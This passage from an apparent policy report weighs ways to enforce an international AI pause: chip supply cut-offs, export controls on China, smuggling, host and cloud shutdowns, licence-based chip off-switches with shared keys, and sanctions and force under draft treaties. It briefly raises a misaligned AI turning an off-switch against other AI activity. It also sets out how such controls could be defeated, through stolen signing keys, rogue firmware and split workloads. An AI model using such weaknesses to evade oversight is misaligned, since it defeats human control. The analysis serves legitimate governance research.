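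The home governments in the table aren't entirely free to use their positions. American rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can pressure Dutch and Japanese suppliers to join a cut-off, or threaten them if they try to impose one on the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American companies also depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems, wafers and memory. But Japan's main effort to develop its own AI for robotics, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and the Japanese government would put that project at risk if it refused to supply American chipmakers.

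### What a violator still has after a cut-off

All these refusals affect only the supply of new chips. A violator could keep using the chips it had already installed, and a breakout would run on those chips from the first day.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total installed worldwide eventually grows at the same rate. The total has recently grown a little faster than sales, tripling in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose a violator has 100 units of compute on the day of the cut-off. If its compute had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have 100 × 2.5ᵗ units after t years. The table also shows what would remain if 10% of the chips failed each year, an assumed rate, and nobody replaced them.

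| Time after the cut-off | Stock if no chips fail | Stock if 10% fail each year | Stock without the cut-off | Computation done since the cut-off, as a share of what it would have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 | 95 | 158 | 79% |
| 12 months | 100 | 90 | 250 | 61% |
| 24 months | 100 | 81 | 625 | 35% |

The last column assumes that no chips fail. It compares the computation a constant stock of chips does in t years with what a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would do in the same time, (2.5ᵗ − 1)/ln 2.5. The loss is small at first because most of the growth would have come later. After six months, the violator has done nearly four fifths of the computation it would have done without the cut-off. A cut-off that starts after a breakout therefore does little to hinder a project that needs only six months.

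A large existing stock of chips is also enough to break any of the proposed limits. A violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about seven hours to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Better algorithms would also help the violator. Scher and colleagues suppose that the number of operations needed for a given capability will keep falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do after two years what would have taken nine times as many chips at the cut-off. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but it could still make up for much of the lost hardware. A chip cut-off would be more effective alongside the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose.

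China wouldn't stay at exactly 100, because it makes some chips itself. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Huawei will add 880,000 in 2026. If all other supply had stopped at the start of 2026, China's stock would still have grown by a little over 40% that year. That is much less than the 150% in the example, and Huawei could produce that much only because it had stockpiled foreign components.

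The cut-off is weakest against the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. If outsiders stopped all deliveries to the United States while China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need a little over two years to catch up, and an American breakout could be over by then. The suppliers would do better to limit deliveries to both countries from the start of the pause. In Gan's model, this also reduces how much the follower's catch-up time can shrink.

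### What the controls on China have achieved

The closest thing to a test of supply denial is the American, Dutch and Japanese campaign to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It shows how well the approach works against a rich and determined state, although it isn't a pause, since it restrains China and leaves its rivals free to race.

The controls have kept China far behind in hardware. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power. Huawei does better on some other measures. Its chips may move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's, and it links 384 of them into one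 system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But its software is less mature, so its chips probably fall further short of Nvidia's in practice than on paper.

Memory accounts for much of the gap. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced that year, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

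China is responsible for some of the shortfall. After Washington again allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, Beijing restricted imports of it. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026. That projected fall reflects Chinese policy as well as American controls.

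Smuggling has made up for a large part of what the controls withheld. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It is based on allegations in indictments and press reports, combined with guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

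A leak of chips that is tolerable under export controls might still ruin a pause. The controls are meant to keep China behind, and losing 3% of the world's chips doesn't defeat that purpose. A pause has to prevent large training runs entirely. If someone could gather even 290,000 H100-equivalents in one place and run them at full speed, the chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour.

Smuggling would be harder under a pause that required every new chip to be tracked from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because there are so few factories, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and a worldwide halt in chip production would need extraordinary political support.

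### Licences, laws and location checks

American policy on chip sales to China has changed often. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. That December it announced plans to approve sales of the H200, a stronger chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the H200 as the most powerful chip ever approved for export to China and argues that the controls should remain. Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China if it gave the US government a quarter of the proceeds. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* mentions another condition, that the exports must not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, which could be hard to show while memory is sold out.

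These reversals are reason to doubt that the United States would act as a guarantor. A developer has less to fear from a threatened cut-off if it expects the licence rules to change within months, perhaps in return for money or a trade concession. The changes also show that Washington uses chip sales for bargaining, so it might be reluctant to reserve them for enforcing a pause.

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would make the existing equipment controls more durable by writing them into law, so that no president could lift them alone. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the act would ban sales of DUV immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, throughout China, and would also cut off servicing and spare parts for the factories of five named Chinese companies. China makes no equivalent machine that can produce chips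 in volume.

A law is a more believable threat than a licence decision because it is harder to reverse. But this also makes it harder to reward a violator for returning to compliance, and a government has less reason to stop a breakout if it expects to remain cut off afterwards. A law written for a pause would therefore need conditions for ending the penalty as well as for starting it.

The bill also shows how long it takes to bring suppliers together. Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls, and the Senate version allows up to 90 more (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). After that, if diplomacy had failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, Washington would impose restrictions on foreign suppliers itself. The two periods total about eight months. Suppliers would need to agree on the cut-off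 in advance, because if they began such talks only after a breach, much of the response window would be gone before they stopped any deliveries.

Even allies may disagree. On 25 November Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing, while the bill's sponsors expected Congress to include it in the annual defence bill. The Dutch government objects that export controls are a national decision and prefers to judge licences case by case. It might be more willing to help enforce an agreement it had signed, but it would still want to protect ASML's sales.

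Other proposals deal with chips after their sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip and for what purpose, but provide no way to do so. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. A supplier could then learn that a chip had left the data centre it was sold to and refuse the buyer further deliveries. Location checks wouldn't reveal whether a chip still in that data centre was training a forbidden model, and the millions of chips already in use may lack the necessary features.

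### Retaliation and substitution

A state that loses access to chips can retaliate by restricting its own exports. China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, lasers and many other components. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced broader controls, which would have covered some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of exports for use in advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the October controls for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China had used a supply threat to get an export control suspended, and a state violating a pause would hope to do the same.

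The Nexperia dispute shows how such retaliation can affect a smaller enforcer. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, citing concerns about its management and the possible loss of technology. Within a week Beijing barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its products. Carmakers in several countries couldn't replace the chips quickly and soon faced shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after Beijing had begun to let shipments resume.

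China has since prepared for similar conflicts. IO+ reports that decrees China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in China for obeying an order to stop servicing machines there. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that a focus on chips makes the United States look stronger than it is and hides China's strength in other areas. But China also depends on other countries. In a study of semiconductor supply shocks, Epoch AI finds China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, even though China is the largest producer of the raw material.

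A violator can also learn to do without its suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Liu argues from this case that using trade as a weapon breaks up supply chains. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, similarly says the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that whatever the Netherlands does, Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market.

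Moolenaar is probably right that China would seek independence anyway, but South Korea's success is weak evidence of how soon China could achieve it, because chemicals are much easier to replace than EUV machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and it expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least then. Memory is a weaker barrier, since Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. China probably couldn't replace everything it lost during a pause of two or three years that began now, but it might during a pause that lasted until 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

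A threat to cut off supply also works only if outsiders are supplying something. If Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falls to 8%, a threat to withhold its chips will deter Chinese developers much less than it would have in 2024. Restricting sales now keeps China's stock of chips small, which would slow any future breakout. Allowing sales under a pause would give China more to lose, but also more chips to use in a breakout. For a short pause, keeping the stock small seems more valuable than having sales to cut off, because a violator can use installed chips immediately and feels the loss of future deliveries only later.

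### How governments could lose the ability to cut off supply

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett assumes a system like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, identifies developments that would undermine it, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The third column of the table below adds what each development would mean for a chip cut-off.

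| Development | Reversibility according to Barnett | Consequence for a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | A violator may already have a hidden supply |
| Chip production spreads beyond places they can track | Difficult | More suppliers have to refuse |
| Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Difficult | Scattered chips become more useful |
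| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | A violator needs fewer new chips |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Existing chips are enough to run it |
| States doubt that anyone will punish violations | Reversible | The threat of a cut-off deters less |

A cut-off can help prevent a frontier model from being trained, but once the model exists, refusing new chips can at most limit how many copies run at once. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

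Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years, which is still a large cluster. At the high end, it would take about 28, and controlling chip sales would be almost pointless. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early because they may recognise it only after passing it.

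To slow the loss, Barnett would have governments locate existing chips and require location checks in the next generation. The checks would have to be permanent and resist tampering, so that a chip couldn't work without confirming where it was. Governments would also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. They would keep chip production concentrated by allowing manufacturing equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections later.

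The advice on existing chips may be the most urgent. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail before efforts to track new ones, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Each year of unrestricted sales adds to the stock inspectors would later have to find, which is growing faster than ever in absolute terms. Limits on new factories are less urgent as long as nobody can build one in secret.

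The advice on equipment is harder to follow, because it depends on guessing who will cooperate later. A pause needs China's consent, but the governments that control the equipment might deny it the machines because they think it is unlikely to accept inspections. Chinese leaders would then have more reason to build an independent supply chain, which Barnett wants to prevent. Barnett also recommends talks in which the United States and China share the locations of their major data centres. Offering China some equipment in return for inspections would give both policies a better chance, though the United States and the Netherlands would first have to agree on what they would sell.

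## Withholding or switching off computing power already installed

Outsiders can cut off a violator's access to some of the chips already installed, through the country that hosts them or the cloud company that rents them out. Engineers have also designed licences that a chip would need to keep working, which someone else could refuse to renew. These measures could interrupt a breakout in progress, which a ban on new chips mostly can't.

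### Host states

A government can order a data centre on its territory to close, or it can cut off the electricity or send police to remove the chips. This requires control of the site but no special technology.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the main example. *New update on Stargate UAE* (Varghese) reports that Khazna, part of the Emirati company G42, is developing Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in October that the first 200 megawatts should come online this year. If each H100-equivalent needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 200 megawatts would run about 140,000 of them. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. The UAE would probably be too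 slow to stop a run of that size, but it could stop a breakout that needed months of computation.

The Emirati government has unusually direct control of the country's electricity. According to The National, state-backed bodies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together, and two of them are building a gas-fired plant specifically for data centres. In a year at full load, the one-gigawatt Stargate site would use about 5% as much electricity as the whole country used in 2025, so its operator couldn't quietly find another supplier. Backup generators could keep the chips running for a while, so to shut them down the government would have to take control of the site as well as the grid connection.

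Closing a data centre stops the computation but doesn't destroy the work already done. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and they can resume from the latest copy wherever they have enough chips. An American company could do so at home, since the United States has most of the world's AI compute. A developer with spare chips but no building to house them might also recover fairly soon. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A host could cause a longer delay by keeping the chips, if suppliers refused to replace them.

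A host's exposure to attack also weakens its ability to enforce a pause. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and by September Amazon was telling customers to leave its Middle East sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Developers who expect to lose a site in a war will keep copies of their work elsewhere, which also protects them against a host that enforces a pause. A host that needs American help to defend its data centres has another reason not to close an American project.

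### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account or stop allocating chips to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as possible today, because providers do it routinely. But providers can't cut off developers that own their chips, and a customer can move its work to another provider or divide it among several.

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military illustrates the problem. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), which noted that its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the Defence Ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage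 and AI services.

By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre, within days of the first article, according to extracts from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. GeekWeek's *Microsoft zwolnił szefa w Izraelu. Chmura Azure inwigilowała Palestyńczyków* reported in May 2026 that the Israeli army was still using Google's and Amazon's services under the Nimbus programme.

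An AI developer could move its files even more easily. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* reports that leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, although it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. A model's parameters take up a tiny fraction of that space. Moving the computation is harder, because the developer has to find another provider with thousands of spare chips. A cloud cut-off would therefore work best if all the large providers had agreed beforehand to join in.

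They would also have to act faster than Microsoft, which took seven weeks. Microsoft relied entirely on its own business records and, citing customer privacy, did not have anyone examine the stored data. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) describes this as a major gap. Enforcing a compute limit may not require examining stored data. Providers' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for automatic warnings when a customer approaches a legal threshold. A customer could still avoid triggering a warning by splitting its work among several providers and staying below the threshold at each one, unless the providers pooled their records.

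### Chips that need a renewable licence

Chips that needed a licence to run would give outsiders some control even over machines in a hostile country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares each licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), includes such licences in its proposal for a worldwide "pause button".

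*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for existing chips. A regulator would issue the licences, because a chipmaker might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. The chip's owner would send its identification number to the regulator, along with any other information the regulator requires, such as the chip's location and purpose. If the regulator approves the request, it would create a small file that identifies the chip and includes a licence number and the number of clock cycles (the basic steps of a chip's operation) the chip may run. The regulator would then sign the file with a private key, a secret number that only it has.

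The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, contains a matching public key that can confirm the signature but can't create one. The firmware checks the signature and makes sure that the licence is for this chip and that its number hasn't been used before. It records the number so that the owner can't reuse the licence, then counts down the cycles the licence allows. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 a little under a week at 1.75 billion cycles per second.

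To refuse renewal, the regulator doesn't issue the next licence. When the count reaches zero, the chip checks for another licence and stops computing if it finds none. Nobody has to send it a stop command, which Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out couldn't reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

A violator can still keep computing until its current licences run out. Weekly licences could stop a breakout that takes months, but they couldn't enforce the limit in MIRI's draft, which a large cluster can exceed within hours. Owners might also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more.

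Shorter licences would stop a violator sooner, but would also make a communications failure more dangerous. If the issuer becomes unreachable, even a compliant owner's chips stop once their licences expire. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

A compromised issuer would be worse, because a thief with the private key could produce unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends backing up keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also asks how to prevent a misaligned AI from using an off-switch to shut down other AI activity.

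The chipmaker's signing key is another weak point in the firmware. Anyone who controls that key can release firmware that lets chips run without a licence. Nvidia is an American company, so a US government that wanted to break out of the agreement could try to make Nvidia release such firmware for chips on American soil. Firmware licences might therefore restrain every country except the United States, which has the most chips.

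Petrie's later design relies on thousands of small circuits throughout the chip instead of firmware. Each circuit would generate a random number and block an essential function, such as addition or data routing, unless it received a signed reply to that number. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. On every chip, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding logic. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state that possesses the chips as a harder case. Each circuit's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a host country could force a new licence decision by briefly cutting the electricity.

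### Shared keys and voting rules

If several states have to sign each licence, they can halt one another's chips by withholding their signatures. If k of the n key-holders must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips.

Suppose there are five key-holders: the United States, China and three outside states. Inspectors accuse the United States or China of a breach. If the accusation is false, each key-holder that judges it honestly has a 10% chance of believing it and refusing to sign. If it is true, each has a 30% chance of signing anyway. Their mistakes are independent. The middle columns of the table show how often each rule leads to a wrongful shutdown (after a false accusation) or a blocked shutdown (after a true one).

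In practice, the accused would always sign for its own chips, and its rival might always refuse. The last two columns assume that the accused always signs, the rival always refuses, and only the three outsiders judge honestly.

| Rule for renewal | Wrongful shutdown, all honest | Blocked shutdown, all honest | Wrongful shutdown, outsiders honest | Blocked shutdown, outsiders honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
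| One outsider holds the only key | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| All five must sign | 41% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Four of five must sign | 8% | 3% | 27% | 3% |
| Three of five must sign | 0.9% | 16% | 3% | 22% |
| Any one signature is enough | 0.001% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that licences could require a signature from only one of several major states, to prevent abuse. If all of them had to sign, any one could shut down a rival's chips at any time by refusing. Requiring only one signature would still let those states act together against smuggled chips or a non-member, but it would not protect against a breakout by one of them, because that state could keep licensing its own chips indefinitely.

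With three signatures out of five required, the two powers' votes cancel out and the outsiders decide. They would shut down 78% of real violators, which is below the roughly 90% chance of success they needed in the extended version of Gan's model, where fear of a race kept the injured country from restarting. Requiring four signatures raises the share of violators shut down to 97%, but it also shuts down an innocent country after 27% of false accusations.

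The outsiders' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because all three would rely on the same inspectors. If they always voted alike, both the three-signature and the four-signature rules would do no better than a single outside key-holder. Extra key-holders would improve the decision only if they had their own sources of information. Even without those sources, extra key-holders would make it harder to steal enough keys or coerce enough of the people holding them.

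The choice of rule also depends on who can insist on one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that major states will demand a veto over changes to the chips' rules, because a majority could otherwise write rules that target one country's chips or models. Smaller states might share a single vote.

### What exists today and what a retrofit would take

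Only the host and the cloud provider could use their powers today. The licences exist only as designs, and no one has built a prototype of a shared-key system, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The estimates in the table come from that study, Petrie's 2024 paper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Measure | Status | Estimated time |
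|---|---|---|
| Closure or power cut by a host | Available | None, apart from the decision |
| Cloud cut-off | In routine use | None, apart from the decision |
| Licences through a firmware update | Design | 3 months for a proof of concept, up to a year to deploy |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Proposal | Under 2 years to design and test, then installation |
| Licence circuits built into new chips | Proposal | 18 months to 4 years to develop, about 4 more to become widespread |
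| Shared keys | Concept | Unknown |

Some of the components are already on the market. Intel sells processors with features that customers can unlock by licence, and Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has most of the security features that firmware licences need. But the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* rates an agreement to detect and respond to computational emergencies as unverifiable today, and found that states might not be able to verify one even after five years of serious effort.

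A firmware update would be cheap, but a chip's owner has to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of warranties and future purchases. This might persuade a company, but not a government that was preparing to break out of the agreement and had all the chips it needed. Inspectors would have to check that each chip had the new firmware and could no longer load the old version.

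Adding a secure processor requires access to every chip. If the work took an hour per chip, a million chips would need about 500 person-years of labour. That is a small expense compared with the chips, which would cost about $30 billion at 2025 H100 prices. The political difficulty would be much greater, because both powers would have to let foreigners inspect hardware inside their most sensitive data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes sealing such a processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

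If development of the built-in circuits started in January 2027, they might become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. They would be too late for a three-year pause that started now, but could be useful under Plan A, which lasts until 2040.

### The objection to a foreign off-switch

Many people doubt that a great power would ever let foreigners switch off its computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the main objection to remote shutdown, ahead of any technical problem. A country whose armed forces, banks and hospitals depended on AI would be at the mercy of whoever issued the licences. Finke adds that an agreement is more likely to be broken if it takes away too much sovereignty, and his analysis assumes that signatories won't be able to halt one another's development. Fear of nuclear war did lead states to accept intrusive international inspections, as he notes,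 but inspectors can't shut down a country's power stations from abroad.

One reply is that if each side could halt the other's chips, neither could abuse its key without risking retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says states probably wouldn't use this power often, but that it would help a lagging state persuade the leader to slow down or share technology.

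In practice, states would not be equally vulnerable. The United States has far more chips to lose, while China could make chips without the lock unless inspectors monitored its factories. A state that secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign for other states' chips, leaving its own as the only ones that worked. To reduce this danger, the same paper proposes letting a majority of key-holders extend the chips' existing permissions when they can't agree on new rules. In the five-member example, two outsiders could then join the victim to keep its chips running.

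A neutral country could host the shared facility for checks that the Oxford report proposes. This would be much easier to accept than Plan A's exchange of entire data centres. A neutral country could also keep some of the licence keys, but it would then have power over both sides and need protection from both. Few countries are suitable. The UAE, for example, is a poor fit because it has built its largest AI project around American companies.

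The most promising reply is to limit what a refusal can stop. Chips could always allow small computations and approved uses, such as running a model that key-holders had already judged safe. A shutdown would then stop new AI development without closing hospitals. Mistaken shutdowns would also do less harm, so the parties could accept a rule that stopped more violators even if it caused more false alarms.

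A limit on chips' performance has to be tight enough, though. Under one licensing scheme described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chips without a licence would fall back to 1% of their normal performance. At that speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, so chips would need to restrict the size of the cluster as well as its speed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a guaranteed minimum level of performance to be very hard to build into early versions. The first off-switches would therefore probably shut chips down completely, which is the kind of off-switch a great power is least likely to accept.

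## Sanctions, trade bans and force against violators and non-members

A government with its own chip factories or a hidden stock of chips may not need anything that suppliers, hosts or key-holders could withhold. Other governments could still close their markets to it, freeze its assets or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Two draft agreements describe how these measures might escalate. One would unite middle powers, countries such as Canada, Japan and India that have influence but can't match the United States or China. The other is MIRI's draft treaty, which the two superpowers would lead.

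### The middle-power agreement

According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and little ability to stop one alone. They could ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". Besides winning, their ally would have to keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war, and go on respecting their sovereignty when it no longer needed them.

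A later draft agreement from the same group would have middle powers put pressure on both superpowers together. Members would accept inspections under a separate verification system, for which the group suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. They would then use trade to push all other countries into the same system.

The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country can show it is willing to take part without having to penalize a superpower while the coalition is still weak. The population test is probably harder to meet. India alone has nearly 18% of the world's people, so India and the European Union together would meet both tests, at least with GDP measured at market exchange rates. Without India, the EU would fall short on population even if Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Japan, Turkey, Britain, South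 Korea, Canada and Australia all joined.

Once the agreement takes effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the verification system pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would define the red lines in advance and set a penalty for crossing each one. All members would act at the same time, both to make the response predictable and to spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

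The drafters hope that the coalition will grow until countries lose more by staying out than by joining. They argue that at some point either superpower could severely weaken the other by joining, and that the last holdout would be isolated from the whole world. But a superpower that joined would have to stop its own frontier development first. If its rival were a few months from superintelligence, joining would mean stopping while the rival finished.

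The drafters accept that timing is crucial, and that even full isolation may not deter a government that thinks total victory is close. The extended version of Gan's model also implies that isolation may fail in that case. The agreement is therefore most likely to work while the superpowers still doubt that superintelligence is near, but that is also when middle powers have the least reason to accept the cost.

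### Disputes and protective actions in MIRI's draft

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Council can investigate. After finding a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

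The United States or China could veto any of these penalties, but Article XII lets any party take protective action by itself. The party needs credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. The target can be a member or a non-member. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may use narrow cyber operations, seize chips or attack the facilities involved.

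To keep such an attack limited, the draft requires the attacker to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and forbids using the operation to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, and can penalize a party that abused the article. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. They think stating it will strengthen deterrence and make the power harder to misuse.

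Article XII gives outsiders a role that the Council doesn't. Japan, for instance, could act against an American or Chinese breakout without asking either government. But the review would be less strict for the United States and China, because each could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified, while Japan couldn't. An earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, which would take most decisions by majority vote, so neither superpower could block such a finding alone. Middle powers would therefore have good reason to ask for this kind of council, and the superpowers would have good reason to refuse.

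The draft is also meant to make non-membership unattractive. Members would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though the coalition could withdraw that access too. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services, so that companies there couldn't undercut members' companies by ignoring the rules. Members' citizens and firms could not fund, host or teach prohibited research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would receive technical help.

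Members have to pay to monitor non-members, even those that never build the AI the agreement restricts. The fewer members there are, the more each pays, which could discourage small countries from joining early. MIRI expects the United States and China to bear most of the cost at first. Once both have joined, few other countries could risk defying the coalition, because most of those with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both.

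Leaving would also be difficult. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. It would still be subject to protective actions after it left. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its chips, but its refusal would warn other states before the notice period ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions.

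| | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Middle powers | United States and China |
| Main targets | Anyone outside the verification system, including superpowers | Violators and non-members |
| Who chooses the penalty | The agreement, which ties one to each red line | The Executive Council, or a single party under Article XII |
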